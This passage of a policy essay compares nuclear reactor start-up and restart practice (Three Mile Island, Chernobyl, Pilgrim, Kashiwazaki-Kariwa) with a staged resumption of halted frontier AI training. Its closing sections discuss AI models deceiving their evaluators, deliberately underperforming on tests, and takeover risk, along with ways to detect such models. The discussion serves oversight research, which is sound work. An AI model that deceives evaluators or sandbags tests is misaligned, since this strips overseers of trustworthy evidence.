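The extent of the other two failures is much harder to judge. Every limit that staff enforce by hand depends on their willingness to stop. A crew that tries to rescue one test may do the same in the next, at a power where the consequences are worse. Managers who don't treat this as a problem may also have overlooked earlier cases, so past results are in doubt as well as future ones. Carrying on past a limit deprives everyone else of the protection it was meant to give, whereas stopping too readily only delays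 the company by a few days.

The crew may have had understandable reasons, since they could see that the valve was the cause and may have thought they could recover. But limits are fixed in advance for moments like this, when the people in the control room have little time and want to finish the test. A week later, a company memo explained the basis for the minimum pressurizer level. Operators who know what a limit protects are probably less likely to treat it as optional, which is another reason to document its basis before the test.

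The company responded with a corrective action plan covering 55 points. NRC inspectors checked progress on the plan as part of a wider review of whether Seabrook was ready for full power. They read documents, watched work and training, and interviewed staff. Someone outside the company had to check the corrections because the company's own judgement was in question. If the only problem had been a faulty valve, the NRC could have relied largely on the company's retest.

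## Hazards that start-up testing missed

Three Mile Island 2, a pressurized water reactor in Pennsylvania, entered commercial operation on 30 December 1978, and its core partly melted 88 days later. Chernobyl 4, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded 28 months after it entered service. A reactor can therefore complete its start-up and still be unsafe. The tests may not cover the hazard, people may see a warning and fail to act on it, or the plant may enter service before all its tests are done. The tests at Three Mile Island largely did not cover the kind of accident that occurred, although there had been warnings. All three failures occurred at Chernobyl.

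### Three Mile Island: a stuck valve and a misleading light

The reactor first went critical on 28 March 1978, exactly a year before the accident. It spent nine months of that year in start-up and three in commercial service. John Kemeny, who chaired the presidential commission that investigated the accident, called the initial fault "extremely small and unimportant" in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979).

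At about 4 a.m., the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine tripped, pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, a relief valve opened to let out steam, and the control rods dropped. Up to this point, the plant had behaved as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

The control-room light for that valve showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. No gauge showed the water level in the reactor vessel itself. The operators were watching the level in the pressurizer, which was rising because the leak was at the top of that tank and steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water up into it. They concluded that the circuit had too much water, when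 it had too little. They cut back the emergency pumps, and about half the core melted.

The President's Commission found that some key indicators were on the back of the control panel and that several instruments went off scale because they were not designed to track an accident. The alarm printer ran more than an hour behind events. Much of the surviving data came from a recorder that the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had installed temporarily for the start-up and never removed.

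Start-up tests could hardly have revealed this combination. Staff check that relief valves work, and they trip the turbine on purpose, but the crew knows what is coming and the equipment usually works. To recreate what happened, they would have had to deliberately cause a loss-of-coolant accident by holding the valve open on a hot reactor, with the light off and the operators unaware. A simulator would be a better place to try this, but the manufacturer's training simulator couldn't show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell.

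### Warnings from two start-ups

Some engineers already knew about the danger. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a new Babcock & Wilcox reactor in Ohio. Its operators also saw the water level rise and cut back the emergency pumps. But Davis-Besse was still in its start-up phase, at 9 percent power, and after about 20 minutes the crew closed a second valve that stopped the leak. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core, and proposed new instructions for operators. The company had not sent these instructions to its customers by the time of the accident.

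Low power limited the harm at Davis-Besse, as intended, but it may also have made the event easier to dismiss. After a fault at 9 percent power, staff need to work out what the same fault would have done at full power.

Three Mile Island had warnings before its accident. Soon after first criticality, its relief valve opened because of an electrical fault, and nothing in the control room showed that it was open. The company then installed an indicator light, but the light showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position. After another incident in April 1978, an operator complained to superiors about problems with the control room. According to the President's Commission, the utility took no corrective action.

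### Chernobyl: shutdown rods that could add reactivity

Chernobyl 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons and boiling water carries away the heat. Because the graphite does most of the slowing, the water affects the reaction mainly by absorbing neutrons. Replacing some of the water with graphite or steam can therefore add reactivity.

Most of the control rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorber, to keep water out of the channel when operators withdrew the rod. With the rod fully withdrawn, this graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod began to fall, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom and added reactivity there, so a scram could begin by speeding up the reaction in the lower part of the core. At 0.4 metres per second, the graphite took about three seconds to cross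 the gap, and full insertion took 18 seconds.

Engineers measured this effect in November and December 1983, during the start-up of Ignalina 1 in Lithuania and of Chernobyl 4 itself. The evidence is in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, which reprints the findings of a Soviet state commission. According to a Soviet letter translated on the website Forgotten Chernobyl, when the 24 emergency rods at Ignalina moved together, they at first added a reactivity of about 0.0002, or 0.03 of the delayed neutron fraction. The effects at Chernobyl 3 and 4 were slightly smaller, according to the same letter.

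This was far below the level at which a reactor becomes prompt critical, so the measurement alone might not have seemed alarming. But the effect depended on the core's power distribution and the reactor's operating state. The design's scientific manager warned that a scram after a drop to half power might add reactivity, and thought it likely that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations".

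Soviet engineers proposed redesigning the rods, reanalysing accidents using the measured rod behaviour, and meanwhile limiting how many rods operators could fully withdraw. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about the effect and promised design changes, but made none, and the plants never adopted the limit. Apparently many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. Chernobyl 4 entered service in December 1983, within weeks of the measurement. The Soviet commission concluded that carrying out the proposals might have prevented the accident there.

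Tests on the new core could not have measured another hazard, a positive void coefficient, because it developed later. The void coefficient is the change in reactivity as steam replaces water. With fresh fuel, losing all the cooling water would have lowered reactivity by about twice the delayed neutron fraction. By 1986 the reactor had settled into regular refuelling, and the same loss would have raised reactivity by four to five times that fraction, because the fuel had changed and operators had removed the first core's extra absorbers. At that rate, turning another 20 to 25 percent of the coolant volume into steam could make the reactor prompt critical if nothing offset it.

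The design documents gave a negative void coefficient for both new and older cores. Experiments later contradicted them, but the Soviet commission found that the designers had not adequately analysed the discrepancy.

### The turbine test that the plant put off

If the plant lost outside power, the backup diesel generators would take time to start and pick up the load. The designers planned to use the turbine until then, because it keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops. It would drive its generator and power pumps that the emergency cooling system relied on. This would work only if the generator could maintain a usable current as the turbine slowed.

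A trial at Chernobyl 3 in 1982 showed that a turbine generator slowing down after its steam was cut off could not supply power for long enough, and that its regulation system needed improvement. Unit 4 entered service the next year without its own test. Engineers ran more trials with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985, and planned another for April 1986. The Soviet commission thought such tests belonged in the start-up program.

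Because of the delay, staff ran the test on a much more dangerous core, which had a positive void coefficient and more than two years of accumulated fission products.

The test also lacked the scrutiny that a start-up program should provide. Soviet rules did not require the plant's managers to get approval for it from the designers or the regulator. The commission found nothing wrong with the basic idea, but concluded that the people who planned the test didn't know how an RBMK would behave under those conditions. The NRC's rule against unanalysed tests is meant to prevent such cases.

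### What happened in April 1986

Staff began reducing power early on 25 April. At 2 p.m. they disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the test procedure required. Kiev's grid controller asked them to postpone the test, so the reactor stayed at about half power until late that evening. Just after midnight, while operators were switching between control systems, its thermal power fell to 30 megawatts, about 1 percent of full power. They raised it to 200 megawatts by about 1 a.m. and went ahead with the test. Xenon was building up and absorbing neutrons, and only a few rods' worth of absorber remained in the core to control the reaction.

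| Time on 26 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:22:30 | Absorber in the core equals 8 standard control rods, by a later calculation; the minimum is 15 |
| 01:23:04 | Valves cut off steam to the turbine, and the test begins |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the scram button |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms signal a rapid rise in power |
| 01:23:49 | A pressure alarm indicates a ruptured fuel channel |
| About 01:24 | Staff feel severe shocks, and the control rods stop before full insertion |

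Four of the eight coolant pumps were running on power from the slowing turbine. As the pumps slowed, less water flowed through the core, more of it boiled, and the steam added reactivity. The emergency shutdown then very probably added more. An explosion destroyed the reactor, and 28 workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months.

The 15-rod minimum offered much less protection than the operators supposed. In calculations cited by the Soviet commission, a scram sharply reduced reactivity when the equivalent of 30 rods was in the core. With 15, it removed less reactivity than the delayed neutron fraction in the first six seconds, and with 7 it added reactivity for the first eight seconds. The operators thought the minimum was meant to help them keep power evenly distributed. The computer that calculated the equivalent number of rods in the core was about 50 metres from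 the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation, and no alarm warned of a low value.

The IAEA's advisory group judged that the scram may well have been the decisive factor in the accident. It added that a pump failure or a broken fuel channel could have caused an almost identical accident, and asked whether it mattered which weakness had come first. Less than a month and a half after the explosion, the Soviet authorities announced that they would add absorbers to RBMK cores, double the minimum to 30 rods, and keep most rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core.

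### What a completed start-up program can show

Under the NRC's guide, start-up tests should demonstrate, "to the extent practical", that the plant will operate as designed and can respond to anticipated disturbances and postulated accidents. Staff can watch the whole plant respond to a turbine trip, but not to a major accident. The guide doesn't cover equipment that existing plants have added for long blackouts and for accidents beyond the design basis (the conditions a plant must be able to withstand).

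| Hazard | Why start-up tests miss it | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accident | Staff cannot safely melt fuel or break a large pipe | Accident analysis and experiments at separate facilities |
| Ageing | The fuel and equipment are new | Regular inspection, using start-up results as a baseline |
| Rare combination of faults | There are far more combinations than tests | Risk analysis, simulator training, reports from other plants |
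| Error in the design basis | The tests share the mistaken assumption | Independent review and new evidence |

Rare combinations of failures are hard to test for because their number grows quickly as more failures are combined. If 50 components can each fail in one way, there are 1,225 pairs of failures and 19,600 groups of three. Watts Bar 2 had just over 40 required tests during its power ascent.

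Repeating a test helps less than one might expect. A relief valve that fails to close 14 percent of the time would still pass 20 trials in a row about one time in twenty, so 20 successes don't rule out a failure rate that high. To show with 95 percent confidence that the valve fails less than once in a thousand attempts, staff would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. They learn much more from a few tests if they also understand why the valve works.

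Start-up tests don't help if the design basis is wrong. In 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, which had been operating for about forty years. The wave was more than twice as high as the plant's owner had planned for. The emergency generators could have passed every start-up test and still been located where the tsunami would flood them.

### Faults that commissioning finds

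There is less systematic evidence than these cases might suggest. *Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, a study by the European Clearinghouse on Operational Experience, analysed 582 reported events related to construction, commissioning and manufacturing. Staff found some of the problems before their plants entered service and others only during later operation, so commissioning misses some early faults. But the total cannot show what share of faults commissioning catches, because it includes only those that plants discovered and reported. A separate review by Stručić looks at events caused by design deficiencies at commercial reactors worldwide.

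People can find a fault and still leave it in place. NS Energy, a trade publication, describes a plant where staff discovered incorrect wiring during commissioning. On the vendor's advice, they changed the operating documents to match the wiring without doing a safety analysis, and the error remained for years. At a construction site, inspectors failed to pass on a warning about missing steel reinforcement when their shift changed, and workers poured the concrete. More testing would not have helped in either case, because someone had already found the fault.

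### The other layers of protection

Nuclear engineers would reply that they never expected start-up testing to make a reactor safe by itself, because they rely on several layers of protection against the same harm, an approach called defence in depth. Accident analysis covers events too dangerous to stage, inspectors look for ageing, and containment limits the radioactive release if everything else fails. Experience at other plants can reveal problems that one plant's tests would miss.

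This reply works if the layers fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each miss one fault in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all of them. But if all three rely on the same mistaken assumption, nearly one in ten could get through. At Chernobyl, the designers' poor understanding of the core weakened the accident analysis, the operating limits and the shutdown system. An AI developer that copied only the plateaus would have only one layer, and would need others that didn't depend on the same evaluations.

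The containment building at Three Mile Island kept most of the radioactive material inside. Chernobyl had only partial containment, and the space around its core could withstand the rupture of about two fuel channels. The Soviet commission found too little research to say whether a full containment building would have markedly reduced the consequences of the disaster.

The industry has worked hard to share experience since these accidents. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA, 2021) describes an international reporting system, the IRS, through which countries exchange lessons from events at their plants. Outside experts from the IAEA and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry founded after Chernobyl, also review new plants before start-up. WANO's *Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) gives guidance on these reviews.

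These arrangements need experienced people, and WANO's *Independent Oversight of Commissioning in Nuclear New Build Projects* (2024) acknowledges a gap in knowledge and experience in all phases of nuclear construction and commissioning. The gap matters most in countries building their first reactors, where plant owners have no earlier start-ups of their own to learn from.

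## Restarting reactors after a long shutdown

The closest nuclear precedents for ending a halt on AI training are reactors that restarted after being shut down for years. Operators may shut a reactor down for that long to rebuild it, to correct failings at the plant, or because an accident elsewhere has led the country to halt all its reactors. The reason for the shutdown largely determines what operators must resolve before restarting.

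| Reason for stopping | Example | Time stopped | What had to be settled before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned rebuilding | Bruce 3, Canada | About three years | New and reassembled systems are ready for fuel |
| Failings at one plant | Pilgrim, United States | Two years and eight months | The owner has corrected faulty equipment and weak management |
| National halt | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan | Nearly 14 years | The plant meets new safety rules, and local government agrees |

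### Planned rebuilding: Bruce 3

The operator of Bruce 3, in Ontario, shut the reactor down in early 2023 to extend its life. Workers installed new steam generators, fuel channels, and feeders (the pipes that connect the channels to the rest of the cooling circuit). The restart had the same four regulatory hold points as Darlington 4's. By 2 June 2026, CNSC had removed all four and Bruce 3 was back at full power.

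Before fuel loading, the amount of testing depends on what happened to each system during the shutdown. The CNSC recommends sorting systems into three categories. Category A systems kept running and need no formal commissioning, but staff should carefully remove any temporary changes. Category B systems were out of use, and some may have been taken apart, so staff may need to confirm that they reassembled them correctly. Category C systems are new or modified, and staff have to test them individually and as part of the whole plant.

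In a project like Bruce 3, the new steam generators would be in category C. A pump that workers disconnected to make room for them would be in category B, and a fire alarm that stayed on throughout would be in category A.

These categories matter much less once the fuel is in. The CNSC advises that testing from fuel loading to full power should be "similar, if not identical" to that for a new plant, probably because unchanged equipment has to work with equipment that has changed. An old valve in perfect condition may still vibrate because a new steam generator has altered the flow through it. For a similar reason, the CNSC requires tests of the whole plant at every reactor, even if an identical one has already passed them.

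When an operator asks to move to the next phase, it should confirm that the systems it will need are available, that it has dealt with any unexpected results, and that staff have checked the operating procedures and completed their training. CNSC's *How regulatory hold points contribute to the safe and successful restart* explains that each hold point covers the people and processes that manage a plant as well as its equipment. During a three-year shutdown, experienced staff may retire and others may lose practice.

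### Failings at one plant: Pilgrim

Pilgrim, a boiling water reactor in Plymouth, Massachusetts, shut down in April 1986 because of three equipment problems. Two involved the main steam isolation valves, which can seal the pipes that carry steam out of the reactor. The valves had trouble opening against normal pressure, and they could close unexpectedly when operators moved a control switch during a shutdown. The third was leakage from the reactor into a cooling system built for lower pressure.

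The NRC soon had wider concerns about how the owner, Boston Edison, managed the plant. It asked the company to assess its own readiness, and in August 1988 it sent a team to inspect the plant's management controls, programs and personnel. *Pilgrim Restart Recommendation* (Collins, 1988) reports that in September the NRC panel overseeing the restart concluded that Boston Edison had resolved the management and technical problems that existed when the plant shut down.

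The NRC's commissioners then authorized the restart in December, and its regional administrator separately decided when operators could withdraw the control rods. Having two decisions was useful because the plant's condition could change between them. Shortly before the commissioners' decision, for example, the company found loose anchor bolts on some pipe supports, and NRC staff planned to check the repair before the regional administrator released the first hold point.

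American operators normally decide for themselves when to go beyond each power plateau, but at Pilgrim the NRC took part in each decision. Boston Edison's *Power Ascension Program* (1988) set test levels near 25, 50, 75 and 95 to 100 percent of full power. It required NRC approval before criticality and again before the reactor exceeded 5, 25, 50 and 75 percent. The company also planned its own management assessment at each test level.

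As a backup to these approvals, the reactor's protection system would shut the reactor down if the crew went well past the approved power level, by mistake or otherwise. Staff would set this automatic shutdown, called a scram, to trigger at 70 percent power during the tests at 50 percent, and at 95 percent during the tests at 75 percent. They would restore the normal setting of 120 percent only after the last approval.

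The program also included special tests of the three original faults. Staff checked that the isolation valves opened as the reactor first heated up, and they monitored the leakage throughout the ascent. They could test whether the valves stayed open during a shutdown only after the reactor reached about 25 percent power. The NRC therefore had to accept the company's repair of this fault before anyone could fully test it.

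### Judging the people at Pilgrim

Seven senior managers assessed the plant's performance, helped by observers on each shift. The control room observers had held senior operator licences or certificates for the same type of reactor. The company gave the assessors ten questions, only one of which was mainly about whether the equipment was safe and reliable. Others were about whether managers knew the plant's current condition, whether operators got technical help in time, and whether the organization was working as a team.

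After the tests at 25 percent, the company planned about thirty days of normal operation, partly to give newly licensed operators experience. Managers would then watch less closely and see how the crews worked under ordinary supervision. This was sensible because a crew may work more carefully when senior managers are in the control room.

Acceptance criteria for teamwork are hard to set. Many of the NRC's findings about people were impressions, such as the finding in its *Reactor Operation up to Seventy-Five (75) Percent Power* (1989) that management was acting "in a cautious, deliberate manner". But inspectors had spent long periods in the control room, sometimes around the clock, and several incidents gave them firmer evidence.

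The reactor went critical at 9:54 p.m. on 30 December 1988, and operators shut it down 20 minutes later because of trouble with neutron detectors. In January they shut it down twice more because of problems with valves connected to the containment. In *Reactor Operation Up To Twenty-Five (25) Percent Power* (1989), the NRC counted the crew's responses to these problems in the company's favour. At Seabrook six months later, a valve fault mattered less than the operators' failure to stop.

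| What the NRC approved | Date | Days since previous approval | Main problems since previous approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality and up to 5 percent | 30 December 1988 | – | – |
| Up to 25 percent | 3 March 1989 | 63 | Three shutdowns because of detectors and valves |
| Up to 50 percent | 26 June 1989 | 115 | Excessive pressure in a backup cooling system |
| Up to 75 percent | 18 August 1989 | 53 | Manual scram, damage to pump equipment |
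| Above 75 percent | 6 October 1989 | 49 | – |

The damage happened on 2 August, while the company was waiting for permission to exceed 50 percent power. A crew was refilling a drained pump with water at about 400 pounds per square inch from a running pump. They had not opened a proper vent, and the pressure bent a steel box on the pump's inlet. The equipment had no safety function, and the company repaired it within two weeks.

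The NRC was more worried about the cause than the damage. The supervisor had used the written procedure only as a guide and told operators to skip parts of it. NRC inspectors also found that an operator had warned two shifts earlier that a seal on the same box had leaked about a year before, at only 80 pounds per square inch. Nobody passed the warning on to the crew that did the work.

Before approving 75 percent power, the NRC's panel considered whether the same weaknesses had caused both the cooling-system incident in April and another event in June. If so, the company's earlier corrections had failed, and the NRC would have had reason to doubt its decision to allow a restart. The panel concluded that the causes were not closely enough related to show this. Inspectors also saw the crews' behaviour change. On several occasions, operators refused to begin a task until it had an approved written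 procedure, although crews had apparently done the same task before without one.

As at Darlington, the regulator let the company defer some work. The company had tested whether its operators could shut the reactor down from outside the control room, and NRC staff let it postpone the second half of this test until a planned shutdown in the autumn.

A company spokesman expected the restart to take about four months, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The test program took nearly a year. On 8 December 1989, while technicians were returning a water-level instrument to service, a false signal scrammed the reactor from about 95 percent power. The same procedure had caused a scram signal in January 1988, when the reactor was already shut down. The company's correction had not fully solved the problem. NRC inspectors recorded that the company finished the program on 14 December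 and that the reactor reached full power on 2 January 1990.

The NRC had allowed the restart over the objections of the state's governor, Michael Dukakis, who considered the local evacuation plans inadequate. The NRC reported on emergency preparations alongside its approvals, but did not wait for the preparations to be finished. When it approved 25 percent power, government agencies had completed only about 40 percent of their planned hours of emergency training.

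Pilgrim's restart also could not guarantee good management in later decades. In 2015 the NRC moved the plant into the lowest performance category in which a plant may keep operating, and Pilgrim closed permanently in 2019.

### A national halt: Japan after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's other reactors shut down one by one, many of them for routine inspections. Two ran again temporarily in 2012 and 2013, but the first lasting restart did not come until August 2015. Most of these reactors had no known fault that a start-up test could have detected, but the country had lost confidence in the assumptions behind all of them, including how large a tsunami they might face.

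Japan first changed those assumptions. The government created a regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), in 2012, and its new safety rules took effect in July 2013. The rules applied to existing plants too, so operators had to reassess earthquake and tsunami hazards and prepare for long power failures and severe accidents.

The NRA then reviewed each plant separately, including its basic design, detailed design and operating rules, and inspected the finished work. In November 2024 it formally rejected a reactor for the first time, because the operator of Tsuruga 2 could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

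Japanese law doesn't require local governments to agree to a restart, but in practice operators also wait for their agreement. This gave local leaders much more influence than Governor Dukakis had at Pilgrim.

The reactors began their staged return to full power only after that. At Sendai 1, the first reactor to restart under the new rules, operators paused the increase at 75 percent in August 2015 because seawater was leaking through damaged condenser tubes. The leak was an ordinary equipment fault in a plant that had stood idle for four years, whereas the new rules were mainly about surviving disasters.

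### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in 2026

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on Japan's west coast, is the world's largest nuclear plant by generating capacity. It belongs to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also owned the reactors that melted down at Fukushima. TEPCO had to show both that the plant met the new rules and that the company was fit to run a reactor.

Unit 6 passed the NRA's main design review in December 2017. According to *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026), TEPCO added filtered vents and equipment to prevent hydrogen explosions, among other measures. But in 2021 the NRA barred the company from operating the plant because of serious security failures, including an employee using a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. It lifted the ban in December 2023. The governor of Niigata, the surrounding prefecture, agreed to a restart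 in November 2025. The prefectural assembly backed the decision the following month, removing the last political obstacle eight years after the design review ended.

TEPCO started the reactor on 21 January 2026. PINA's *Japan restarts nuclear power plant almost 15 years since Fukushima disaster* (2026) reported the restart the next day, after an alarm in the control rod equipment had interrupted it. TEPCO shut the reactor down to investigate and found that the alarm had reacted to small changes in electric current that were within the safe range. It changed the alarm's settings and restarted the reactor on 9 February. As at Vermont Yankee, the operator changed a setting after the plant had reached it, so the decision depended on how well TEPCO understood the signal.

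The plan for raising power included another shutdown at about half of full output, so that staff could inspect equipment that had not handled steam since 2012. The NRA was to carry out its final inspection at full power, before the reactor returned to commercial operation. Yamaguchi reported that by June the plant was generating electricity again.

Even so, TEPCO postponed the restart of the plant's next reactor in November 2026 because of a construction problem, according to *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026). *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (Haberler, 2026) identified the reactor as Unit 7 and reported that late work on a counter-terrorism facility would delay it by more than a year. The new rules require this facility, which would let staff control a reactor after a deliberate attack,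 but give operators extra time to build it. Sendai 1 missed its deadline in 2020 and had to shut down again, though it had been running normally for years.

Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. By June 2026, only 15 of them had restarted. Operators have permanently closed 21 others, including all ten of TEPCO's reactors in Fukushima.

### Why a restart needs two kinds of condition

Before a reactor restarts, someone must have dealt with whatever caused the halt. Before each later step, the plant must have behaved as predicted at its current level, and there must be good reason to expect the same at the next. Meeting the restart condition is no evidence that the later conditions have been met, or the reverse. For example, Tsuruga 2 might have passed every test at power and still have stood above an active fault, and building a new sea wall could not show whether a plant's condenser tubes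 leaked.

The two kinds of condition also need different evidence and often different people to judge it. Test engineers can compare a temperature with a prediction, but they have no special authority to decide how large a tsunami Japan should prepare for or whether the public should trust TEPCO again. The regulator answered the first question, and local politicians had a large say in the second.

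Bruce 3 shows that a restart condition need not involve any failure. Its operator had shut it down to do a defined piece of work and could restart it once that work was complete. After an accident or a management failure, it is much harder to say what would count as finished. The NRC also faced this problem at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant it had ordered shut in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. Congress's auditors reviewed that restart in *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*. Without criteria, supporters of a restart can declare the problem solved too early, and opponents can keep adding demands.

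Regulators cannot always write the restart criteria when the halt begins, because they may not yet understand what went wrong. Japan took more than two years to replace its rules. Even after a restart, regulators may find that the original problem remains, as the NRC recognized when it looked for a common cause behind Pilgrim's incidents. If a failure at a later step has the same cause as the halt, repeating the test is not enough, and the regulator needs to reconsider whether the restart was justified.

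AI training might be halted because developers could not tell whether a model was deceiving its evaluators. Good test results from the first small model trained afterwards would not show that the problem was solved, because that model might be deceiving them too. Developers would need separate evidence that their tests could detect deception before using those tests to justify each larger training run.

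## A stepped resumption of AI training on the reactor model

Researchers have drafted several plans for halting or slowing frontier AI training. Most of the plans describe how to impose a limit in far more detail than how to raise it, and reactor practice could help with the latter.

### Plans to halt, cap or pace training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium.

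The 2025 draft bans training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must open its code and data to inspection, estimate the compute, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Either country's inspectors can refuse. During the run, an international technical body can ask for checkpoints and order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour.

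The head of the technical body can change these limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. The body also tests models trained below the limit to judge whether the limits need revising.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues leave open the terms for lifting it but suggest some possible conditions. One is years of success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Others are a consensus that alignment methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. These conditions help in deciding whether to restart training, but not how large the first run should be.

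In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out four options for the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*. It suggested starting with a pause, during which companies could use their chips only to run existing models for customers. The pause would last until the government had rules under which training could resume.

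Those rules might reserve 70 percent of a company's compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, and the government would adjust the shares as it measured capabilities. Alternatively, companies might have to wait at least nine months after a model finished training before using it in their own research. The group prefers a limit on risk, with independent assessors estimating the danger from each company's future work.

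Under the nine-month rule, the limit rises automatically. A model becomes eligible because time has passed, whatever its test results, as if a reactor operator raised power every few weeks without reading the instruments. The risk limit is closer to a hold point, but the group acknowledges that its example of 1 percent per company per month is very high. If three companies each ran an independent 1 percent risk every month, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover within a year would be about 30 percent.

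*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, comes closest to a stepped resumption. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the United States and China stopping all new training runs, negotiating, and then resuming under rules that require companies to publish their algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause again, with AI at about the level of the best human experts.

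Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, expects developers to stop and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to start some training runs over. In the interview, published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he also described hidden failures that tests might not reveal until it is too late. If alignment remained unsolved, the later pause could last indefinitely.

A proposal from September 2026 borrows the idea of breakout time from the old Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. It would set the limit low enough that a skilled, well-funded team that broke the rules would need two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities. AI already speeds up AI research, so a limit just below the danger level would leave inspectors little time to react. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority could lower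 the limit and order developers to destroy their most capable models.

An older set of compute rules has two thresholds that rise slightly every day, so that the end of a pause doesn't cause a sudden jump. Inspectors must watch any run above the lower threshold and may pause it. A run above the higher threshold needs approval from a large majority of an expert board and from every participating state.

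| Plan | Who decides | Evidence | How the limit rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Inspection of code and data, tests of smaller models | By revision; conditions for ending the halt remain open |
| US pacing options (AI Futures Project) | US government, with outside auditors | Compute use, capability measurements, risk estimates | By adjusting the shares, the age rule or the risk limit |
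| AI 2040 (AI Futures Project) | United States and China | Published research, mutual audits of data centres | Both countries raise a ceiling together, then pause |
| Breakout time | The authority overseeing the pause | Estimated time needed to reach dangerous capabilities | Adjustable, but with no terms for ending the pause |
| Two rising thresholds | Inspectors, an expert board and states | Tests during the run, the case for its safety | A little every day |

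None of these plans is modelled on reactor start-up, and no published work seems to be. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) draws instead on the history of reactor design, in which engineers learned to build inherently safe reactors rather than add safety devices to unsafe ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a separate decision before each new computing cluster and each frontier training run. The recommendation is modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, which built larger accelerators over time, and is partly meant to spread out the investment.

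Using reactor start-up as a template for resuming AI training is therefore new, though these plans already contain some of the template's parts. Engineers have also adapted staged testing to unusual reactors, including SNAP-10A, which was launched into space in 1965, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Nuclear Energy*.

### What must be in place before a run

A stepped resumption would begin with a restart condition, which deals with the reason for the halt. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest would be hard to apply, because people could argue for years about whether a research field was strong enough. A public statement they cite has the same problem. Its signatories wanted a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

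A condition that developers could clearly fail would be better. If the halt was about deception, for example, independent researchers could train 60 small models to deceive, mix them with honest ones, and ask evaluators to pick them out. If the evaluators caught all 60 and wrongly flagged few of the honest models, the evaluators could be 95 percent confident of missing fewer than 5 percent of models like these. A larger model might deceive in ways that nobody had thought to imitate, so this result could justify only a small first run.

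Developers would also have to decide how much compute to start with. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. If research continued at that rate through a three-year halt, a developer could do with one unit of compute what had previously taken 27. A first run at the old limit could then produce a model far more capable than any before it. To avoid this, developers could train small models with the new methods until one matched the last model that everyone had accepted as safe enough. The compute used to train the matching model would be the starting point, C. Staff at a refurbished reactor similarly retest new and modified systems before relying on them.

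The measure of compute should cover the whole training process. Regulators have often concentrated on the first phase, pretraining, but *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that recent events have undermined the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the main source of new capabilities. The older two-threshold rules would also count the compute behind any earlier model that a developer builds on or uses to generate training data. Otherwise, a developer could split one large run into several small ones.

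Before each run, the developer would register a forecast range for every test result and state what it would do if a result fell outside that range. *Certified Safe* (2024) similarly proposes that developers submit projections with their applications, which officials would compare with checkpoints during training. If, a third of the way through training, the model already matched the best existing models and seemed likely to improve much more, a board could pause the run. Since a bad forecast would delay the developer, it would have a reason to forecast carefully.

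It would also be tempted to make the range very wide. A range as wide as the one for Arkansas Nuclear One's temperature coefficient would be of little use to the authority, so the authority should set a maximum width. A result below the range should also count as a miss, because the model may be deliberately underperforming. AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect this, for example by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing how much it improves.

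Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. In a stepped resumption, a poor forecast would be useful information, because the developer would have to stop when the forecast proved wrong.

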